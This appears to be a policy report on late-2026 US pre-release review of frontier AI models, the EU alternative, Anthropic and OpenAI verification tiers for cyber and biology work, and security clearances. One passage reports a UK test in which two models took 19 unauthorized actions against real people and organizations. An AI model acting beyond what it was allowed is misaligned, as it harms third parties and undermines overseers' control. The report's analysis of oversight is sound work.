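While the government was still dealing with Anthropic, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

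On 26 June, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing the model first to a few "trusted partners" at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. The partners, whom OpenAI did not name publicly, could use the model through its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that day that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

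The announcement does not make clear whether the government had to approve the list of partners or only saw it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) described a memo in which Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Approval is more likely, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff. The public wording also allows for it, since OpenAI could have shared a list that officials then cleared.

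The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Terra, which OpenAI compared in performance to GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. Even Sol, the strongest version, fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The government may have had other evidence, but it published none, and the classified threshold for covered models was not due until August.

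9to5Mac reported that OpenAI widened the preview to users around the world on 7 July and announced general release for 9 July. Axios wrote on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light". The restriction had lasted 13 days. OpenAI had already been previewing the model to the government for about a month, so GPT-5.6 reached officials first, then partners, then the public. This was the sequence set out in the executive order, although the framework did not yet exist.

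OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including defenders. It accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release.

### The framework finalized in August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a person familiar with the discussions who said that only a handful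 of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be true, because there was more than one meeting that day.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They asked companies for versions as close to release as possible, although the order had invited questions about models still in development.

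During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. An incident in July shows why these precautions are needed. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards for the test, which contributed to the problem.

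The framework also limits access to a model by "employees" during the review, but it is unclear from the reports whose employees these are. Nolan took them to be the developer's own staff, which would restrict internal use of unreleased models, and a company might have to stop using its best model for a month. They could equally be government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider threats when officials have access.

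The framework does not currently cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its text reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell reported that officials told companies they might include open models later.

On security grounds alone, excluding open models looks backwards, because a check before release would be worth more for them. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. However, the open models that most worry Washington come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to volunteer for checks. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Including open models would therefore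 mostly add work for American developers.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, soon requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its own request, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased. That had not changed by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

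### The NSA's aims

The NSA decides which models are covered, but in late August a top agency official said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the programme.

The case for giving the NSA a large role in this is that it employs experts in advanced attacks and can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of what other states can do. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. The order allows for restrictions on how the government may use a model during the 30 days. Only the participants have seen the terms that would determine whether the NSA could use a borrowed model in its own operations or keep the flaws it finds secret.

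Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned", and she has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to do that.

### Licensing in practice

Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this charge on 26 June, just after GPT-5.6 went to its first partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. Conner made the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner argued that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did, because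 the government decided what standard a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it.

The events of June support much of this. Lutnick used the word "approve" for what his department did to Fable 5, and Altman used it for the government's treatment of OpenAI's customers. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's, but OpenAI made its choice two weeks after the government took a competitor's best models away from hundreds of millions of people.

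Conner's claim that the administration was punishing companies that did not comply with its requests is a less convincing part of the charge. The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the directive was not a penalty for skipping review. It was closer to a product recall, prompted by new evidence. This may worry other developers more than a penalty would, since cooperating before launch does not assure them that a release will stand.

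The government can point to the text of the order, which rules out mandatory licensing. The framework also leaves open models alone, and both restrictions in June ended within three weeks. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and there is no sign that officials delayed it. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without Congress or an existing statute, and expected courts to stop any attempt. That prediction depended on the government needing a formal permit system, but a legally doubtful directive and a White House request briefly had much the same effect.

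The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* objected that the order ruled out a mandatory system. It argued that a government test for dangerous models was the foundation such a system would need to be workable. Anthropic took a similar position. Even in its protest of 12 June, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress set out a transparent and fair process for using it.

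On the evidence to November, "licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 between 12 and 30 June and, a little more loosely, what happened to GPT-5.6. The term is harder to apply to the August framework, because licensing would prevent a developer that refused to take part from releasing its model, and no company is known to have tested this by refusing.

### Secrecy and the smaller laboratories

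The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to classify the benchmark, because if the test questions leaked, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and other countries would learn which abilities the United States fears most. But it is a poor reason to hide the rules on confidentiality, access logs or how a company applies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted the argument for classifying the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

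The order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The second reason for not publishing the framework, that its text will change, applies to most government rules, and agencies often publish drafts of those.

Secrecy helps large laboratories. Three of them commented on the draft, so they could shape the rules and plan for them while smaller companies waited. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Some developers of open models also feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

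But the largest laboratories also bear most of the burden. Axios reported that companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, which would spare them the delay and perhaps a month of restrictions on their own staff, and may let some of them catch up a little. A small developer whose next model might be covered is in the worst position. It does not know where the threshold lies and may have no one in Washington to ask, so it cannot tell customers when the model will be available.

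Who becomes a trusted partner may matter more than who joins the review, because early access can give a security company an edge over its rivals. Glasswing could also give its members that edge, but Anthropic chose them itself and published the names of its launch partners. Under the order, the government helps choose the partners and has not named those it favours. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether allied governments could qualify.

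### The European alternative

The European Union also claims a right to examine powerful AI models, but it has published its rules. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documents and any other information needed to check that it is complying with the law. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if those documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.

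| | Order 14409 and its framework | Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Presidential order, relying on consent | Legislation |
| Which models | Closed models above a classified cyber threshold, by press accounts | General-purpose models, with published criteria for those posing systemic risk |
| Who examines them | Officials from several agencies, with the NSA deciding coverage | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
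| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No fixed period before release |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the order | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, drew the same contrast between the secret American benchmark and Europe's public criteria. The Act presumes, for example, that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer can apply this test before training begins, though computing power is a crude guide to danger, and a capable hacking model could fall below the threshold.

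The European powers are compulsory, and in that respect harsher than the American framework, but they give developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and give the developer time to respond. The letter Anthropic received arrived late on a Friday afternoon, took effect immediately and did not explain the technical concern.

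A procedure like Europe's would probably have been too slow if the Amazon report had revealed a serious danger. Article 93 separately allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it is not designed for action within hours. The Act also gives the Commission no role in choosing a model's first customers.

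## The verification tiers in force at the end of 2026

While the White House kept its framework for covered models private, Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed rules for their own customers. By December each company had a cybersecurity programme with more than one level, developed from smaller schemes from the spring. Each also vetted biologists separately.

### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

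Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the programme. On 6 October, Anthropic split it into three tiers and added the Mythos models. Every tier now includes the same models (Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), and the tiers differ in the work they allow.

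Anthropic sets the conditions in the table. A red team is a group that attacks an organization's systems, with permission, to test its defences. API keys are the secret codes that customers' programs use to connect to Claude.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
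| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of a genuine testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, API keys replaced at least weekly, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
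| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Most security staff need only Defense Access. If a hospital's security team finds suspicious software on a server, it can use this tier to take the software apart and work out what it does. To write a similar attack and test whether the hospital's defences would catch it, the team needs Red Team Access.

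Specialized Access is for teams that test things like flight operating systems, power grids and interbank payment networks. A power company does not qualify automatically, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

Some activities remain off limits at every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), extortion, election interference and physical damage. A Specialized team can therefore use Claude to look for a way into a grid's control software, but not to damage a transformer. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

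### Evidence and security controls

Applicants for Defense Access mainly have to prove who they are. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and business registration number, and an owner or administrator of the account must submit the application.

Red Team Access requires much more. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a real security programme, for example with a current certificate under the ISO 27001 security standard or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must give its name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test beforehand. It must also show skill through professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams face similar requirements but don't have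 to show that they have a security programme.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. This is sensible, since a criminal could quickly invent a security company but would struggle to get it listed in an accreditation body's register.

The security controls guard against stolen accounts, and Anthropic is due to tighten them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Users will then need a phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that does not work on a fake website.

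They will also have to stop using long-lived API keys, because anyone who copies one can pass for the customer. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a customer's program proves its identity through a system the customer already uses and receives a temporary credential.

In Claude Console, the website where organizations manage their API accounts, Defense Access works with API keys that expire within seven days until 15 December. After that, it will not work with API keys at all. A team that uses a key to connect Claude to its malware scanner, for example, will have to rebuild the connection without one, or its workspace will lose its relaxed safeguards.

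The published rules for the upper two tiers are slightly inconsistent. Applicants attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console requires them to turn the keys off. A firm would be wise to plan for the stricter rule.

### Waiting, reapplying and losing access

If an applicant for a higher tier already qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it finishes the review. When Red Team reviews run late, a testing firm can then at least analyse malware and check reported flaws while it waits.

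An organization that Anthropic turns down keeps any tier it already has and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic suggests reapplying when the applicant has stronger evidence or when something has changed. Applicants can't edit or withdraw an application after sending it, so anyone who chose the wrong account or kind of verification has to apply again.

Even after approval, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company that has promised its customers a service based on Claude therefore needs another way to deliver it.

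### The government's part in Specialized Access

Anthropic reviews every Specialized application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It does not name the agency involved or say how much of an application officials see or whether they can veto an applicant.

Government officials can probably confirm more easily than an AI company that an applicant has permission to attack a power grid, and they may know things about the applicant that Anthropic does not. But applicants have to describe the systems they test and the attacks they can't carry out with Red Team Access, and a European grid operator might hesitate to share that with US officials, who also receive intelligence from an agency that breaks into foreign networks.

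Specialized Access resembles the selection of trusted partners under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic's rules do not connect the two. It covers what approved teams can do with models that Anthropic already sells.

### A testing firm with 78 seats

Suppose a penetration-testing firm has 70 testers and eight administrators who manage its accounts but do no testing. It applies for Red Team Access through Claude Console.

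As an established firm, it needs only one of several proofs, but that proof must be in its own name. It could show a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or authorization to assign CVE numbers. A flaw credited only to one of its employees would probably not count.

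A smaller firm with none of these has a longer list to get through:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The 70-tester firm has CREST accreditation, and Anthropic approves the firm. An administrator creates a workspace (a section of the Console account with its own members and settings) and adds all 70 testers. The firm appears to have five unused seats.

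In fact the firm is over the limit, because Anthropic counts every administrator of the organization as a user. It is using 78 seats, and the limit is 75. Every workspace in the organization loses its access under the programme until the firm is back within the limit. Taken literally, this would include a workspace that has only Defense Access, even though Defense Access has no default limit of its own.

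The firm has to free three seats, because eight separate administrators leave room for only 67 of its 70 testers. Taking administrator rights away from three of the eight would be better than removing three testers, as all 70 testers could then keep working. The firm could also make a few testers administrators and remove some of the separate ones, since a person who does both jobs presumably takes up one seat.

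The Console shows the number of seats in use, so a careful administrator can avoid the problem. The firm can give Red Team seats only to members of the team named in its application, and each of them must meet the tier's security requirements.

### Why client work needs another approval

Once the firm is back within its limit, it can use Claude to attack its own website, but not its clients' websites. Anthropic's first approval establishes that the firm is genuine and keeps its accounts secure, but doesn't cover how the firm serves its clients or who sees the model's output. If clients could prompt Claude through the firm, people Anthropic had never checked would in effect have Red Team Access.

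The firm therefore applies again to offer a managed service. It describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Its staff must review everything before it goes to a client. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before making this second application, the two reviews will together take about three weeks, even if both meet their targets.

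Each service needs its own approval. A firm that tests websites and also sells exercises in which its staff imitate a criminal gang may have to apply twice. Serving clients without approval breaks the programme's terms and can lead to removal.

Anthropic treats independent bug-bounty research as internal use, so a freelance researcher with Defense Access could look for flaws in a bank's website under the bank's public reward scheme without a second approval. A firm the bank hired to examine the same website would need a second approval because its work counts as external.

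Security companies that want to build Claude into software they sell can apply only at the Defense Access level, and only if their customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

### Data retention

By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. The retention period for Mythos models is still 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme without retention, but only for internal work.

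With an exemption, the testing firm could keep weaknesses in its own systems out of Anthropic's records, but apparently not weaknesses in its clients' systems.

Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps prompts and responses on infrastructure the customer controls and monitors them there automatically. It was not yet generally available. Until it is, only organizations with a retention exemption can use the programme on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, because Bedrock does not support the human review of safety flags that the programme normally requires.

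### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI now sells its security tools under the name Daybreak. Anyone who wants fewer refusals outside its ready-made security plugin must apply for one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. OpenAI applies them differently to different models:

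| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
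| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

The older GPT-5.5-Cyber remains open only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

Individuals aged 18 or over, including freelance researchers, can apply for Blue but not Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, so a verified freelancer faces the same safeguards on those models as any other customer.

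In April, OpenAI argued that nobody should pick winners and losers in cybersecurity, while Anthropic reserved Mythos Preview for a small group. By December, a freelancer could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2 but had no general way to get relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. The two companies have almost swapped positions on who can get access. Anthropic compares less well on the work it permits, because Defense Access does not cover writing exploits.

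The factors OpenAI considers when it reviews an application include the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement, and probably helps a company whose software protects thousands of others more than one that wants to test only its own systems.

OpenAI warns that a purchase or commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. A company that needs Red for a project should wait for approval before signing a large contract, or make the contract conditional on approval.

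### Turning Daybreak on

Approval changes nothing by itself. An organization has to take two more steps before its staff see fewer refusals:

1. An administrator enables Daybreak for particular users, or for a particular project in the API.
2. The user turns it on for the request. In the Codex app this means moving a switch that is off by default, and in the API it means adding a setting to the request.

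If a tester forgets to use the switch, OpenAI applies its standard safeguards and may refuse the task. This will confuse some people, but unlike access that is always on, it lets a developer who mostly does ordinary programming use the relaxed safeguards only for the one task that needs them.

Choosing a tier is also separate from choosing a model. An API customer who selects Daybreak Red in a request gets whichever model the request names. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the customer must also name it in the request, and OpenAI must already have approved the organization for it.

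That approval has its own security conditions. OpenAI verifies the organization's security set-up, and API requests must come from approved network addresses. A project under zero data retention also needs a feature called Private Safety Processing. Red approval alone gives an organization access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, but not to its successor.

OpenAI lets approved users test systems that belong to someone else if they have explicit permission, so a testing firm's staff could apparently use Daybreak on a client's network without a second approval. In this respect, OpenAI's rules on client work are simpler than Anthropic's. But the firm can't give clients access to Daybreak or build it into a service they use. OpenAI directs companies that want to do either to a separate partner programme.

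### What approval changes

These programmes can change a model's safeguards, give the customer a different model, or do both. Daybreak Blue changes only the safeguards, so a Blue user who asks GPT-6 Sol to analyse malware is using the same model as everyone else, with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red relaxes the safeguards on general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which other customers can't use.

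For members, Anthropic's programme relaxes the safeguards on the generally available Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and provides access to Mythos 5.2, which is not on general sale. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, like their predecessors, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic attributes the gap between their scores to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

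A security team may be able to use Opus with verified access instead of Mythos. On the CVE Rediscovery test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3%. Opus offers much of Mythos's ability if the team's tier removes the blocks that affect its work.

The scores are less useful for choosing between companies. Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on another cyber test, but the two models were tested on different sets of tasks, so the figures can't show which model is better.

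Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 begin at $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for the same amount of output, a fifth less than Mythos 5 cost in June. Approval in one field does not carry over to another. A firm with Specialized Access is still subject to the same biology safeguards as any other customer, so a cyber researcher cannot use that access to get help with a virus genome.

### Verification for biologists

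Fable 5's classifiers cover biology as well as cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on the model by about 85% because the safeguards had caught too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

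Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions, which left professional researchers with the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants.

By December, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the *Life Sciences Verification Program*. Anthropic says on the model's product page that those it admits are vetted, but gives no admission criteria. This makes it hard for a small biotechnology company to judge whether applying is worth the effort. In the cyber programme, by contrast, a firm can check in advance which accreditation it needs.

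The benefit may also vary by field. When Anthropic tested its models on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. A protein designer might therefore gain more from relaxed safeguards than from a stronger model.

OpenAI has published more about its criteria. The requirements in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* are the same as those in OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences*. Applicants must:

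- complete the application accurately
- have an identity and an organizational affiliation that OpenAI can verify
- have authority to apply for their organization or its proposed users
- have a biology research purpose that fits their institution's mission
- be willing to supply further documents or explanations.

The condition about an institution's mission gives OpenAI a way to judge a request without knowing the applicant's intentions. A public health laboratory, unlike an advertising agency, has an obvious reason to study how a virus spreads between people. But the condition works against independent researchers, who have no institution. OpenAI's cyber programme, by contrast, does admit individuals, at least to Daybreak Blue.

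OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted access to the company's services for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Before granting access, OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

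OpenAI also has a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organizations can apply to the *Rosalind Biodefense Program* for free access to it through the API. Their projects must be defensive, such as modelling epidemics, watching for outbreaks or developing medical countermeasures. Applicants may propose a new tool or ask for help with an existing one. Those with an existing tool explain how it would make society more resilient and what support they need.

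This programme offers access but also selects projects for their public benefit, so it is partly a grant. A company developing an ordinary cancer drug might be trustworthy and still not qualify for free use.

### Checking people and watching what they do

An initial identity check can't show what a scientist will ask six months later. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a research proposal for controlling access to biological AI, adapts a method from banking. Banks verify new customers and then monitor their transactions for signs of money laundering. Verification lets them trace an account to a person, and monitoring lets them notice when that person's behaviour changes.

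The proposal's three tiers are layers of protection rather than grades of user. The first verifies the researcher's identity and makes an institution accountable for that person. The other two screen the model's outputs and look for suspicious patterns in the researcher's use over time. A researcher who asked one harmless-looking question a week might pass every output check and still attract attention once the questions added up to a method for making a toxin.

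The proposal avoids building a new bureaucracy by relying on checks that research institutions already carry out, such as hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. This would make the system cheaper and quicker to set up. Its weakness is that these checks vary between institutions. A large university's biosafety committee may examine projects closely, while a new company may have no committee, and an AI developer would need some way to tell the two apart.

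No developer is known to have adopted the proposal as it stands, but existing cyber programmes combine similar measures. Anthropic verifies applicants and normally retains their data to monitor for misuse. If it finds misuse, it knows which organization to contact or remove.

### Cloud resellers and other developers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds but do not decide who joins the Cyber Verification Program. A customer links its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and applies there. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, an approved customer must also accept an extra safety agreement and share data with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Access to Mythos on these clouds begins about five business days after approval.

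Amazon Bedrock also offers some of OpenAI's models under Daybreak, including GPT-5.6 Cyber for customers with Red. A security team can therefore buy restricted models from two developers on one cloud, but needs separate approval from each developer.

Developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI may also vet customers for their own models. Google gave the US government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but that does not show whether it also vets the model's customers or sorts them into tiers. A team that wants to use Gemini or Grok for sensitive work should ask Google or xAI rather than assume that ordinary terms apply.

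## Security clearance and commercial verification compared

Both US security clearances and developers' verification programmes require people to prove something about themselves before they get access. But officials who grant a clearance are deciding whether to trust someone with the government's secrets, while a developer is deciding whether to let a customer use AI capabilities that could harm other people.

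### How the government clears a person

Nobody can apply for their own clearance. According to the *FAQs* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) publishes for contractors' security officers, a cleared company identifies the jobs that require classified information and nominates the employees who do them. It can also nominate a recruit who has accepted a written offer, provided the job starts within 30 days of the clearance. *Executive Order 12968* (1995, since amended), which sets the basic rules for clearances, prohibits agencies from approving more clearances than the work requires. With rare, limited exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

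The employee fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. For a Secret clearance, investigators check national and local records and the person's credit. A Top Secret investigation goes further and includes a records check on a spouse or live-in partner. The employee must also consent to investigators obtaining financial and foreign-travel records if they later have grounds for concern. That consent lasts until three years after access ends.

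Trained adjudicators then compare the results with 13 guidelines published by the Security Executive Agent (2017), the official in charge of clearance policy across the government. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, money, drugs, criminal conduct and misuse of computers, among other things. Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and how likely it is to recur. An applicant with a brother abroad can still be cleared, depending on which country the brother lives in, what he does there and whether the applicant might ever have to choose between the brother's interests and those of the United States.

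One serious problem can still be enough to refuse a clearance, and lying on the questionnaire counts as a problem in itself. An adjudicator can recommend an exception if specific precautions would control the risk, but must otherwise resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

Even a cleared employee must have a need to know. Employees can appeal against a finding that they do not meet the standards for a clearance, but not against a finding that their job no longer requires access.

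The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. In the early 2020s it largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security staff to possible problems, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Cleared people in the defence system still update their questionnaire every five years.

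### Appeals, and who may hear them

Contractors' employees have had a right to a hearing in security clearance cases since 1960. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Overview* traces this right to a 1959 Supreme Court ruling that rejected a clearance process in which people could not cross-examine witnesses.

Before refusing a clearance, the government must send the employee a statement of reasons. The employee can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where a lawyer or friend can represent them. The losing side has 15 days to appeal to a board, which checks the judge's decision for errors and accepts no new evidence. If the refusal stands, the employee generally has to wait a year before reapplying through an employer.

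The odds in clearance cases favour the government. It needs only "substantial evidence", which Jones explains in *DOHA Hearings* is a lower standard than showing that its case is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

Military personnel and civilian defence staff have less protection. According to DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*, its judges hear them in person but only recommend a decision. An appeals board in the person's own part of the department makes the decision. Under the 1995 order, an agency head can also withhold a step in the review by certifying that the step would reveal classified information.

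DCSA had recently begun holding hearings too, but a Justice Department legal opinion ended the practice in May 2026. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that the opinion relied on the order's guarantee of a personal appearance before an authority "other than the investigating entity". Because DCSA investigates, it could not also hear the appeals. The Pentagon's general counsel declared the decisions from those hearings void and sent the cases to DOHA, and also found problems with the right to a lawyer, witness testimony and timely access to the evidence.

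People who lost at those hearings may therefore get another review. Some who won may also get one if DOHA finds that an error probably harmed national security.

### What each gate checks and protects

General availability means release to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms and pays. The table compares it with developer verification and a personnel clearance.

| | General availability | Developer verification | Personnel clearance |
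|---|---|---|---|
| What is checked | Payment and acceptance of the terms | Identity, type of work, account security | Loyalty, character, finances, foreign ties, past conduct |
| What is protected | The public, through the same safeguards for everyone | The public, from misuse of abilities that those safeguards block | Classified information |
| Who decides | The developer, usually automatically | The developer, sometimes with the US government | Government adjudicators |
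| After a refusal | Try another product | Reapply, after seven days at Anthropic | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal |
| Does approval carry over? | No, each developer has its own terms | Not to other developers, and at Anthropic not to the customer's other organizations | Usually, to other agencies, but each must confirm a need to know |

The biggest difference is the recourse after a refusal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to their cyber programmes describe no hearing and no appeal outside the company. That is normal for a business choosing its customers, and a rejected security tester can usually do the job with other tools, if more slowly, whereas someone who loses a clearance may lose a career. Still, a testing firm whose rivals all have access could lose contracts because of a reviewer's mistake that only the AI company can correct.

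### One analyst, three routes

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance studies malware at a defence agency contractor and wants an AI model to help.

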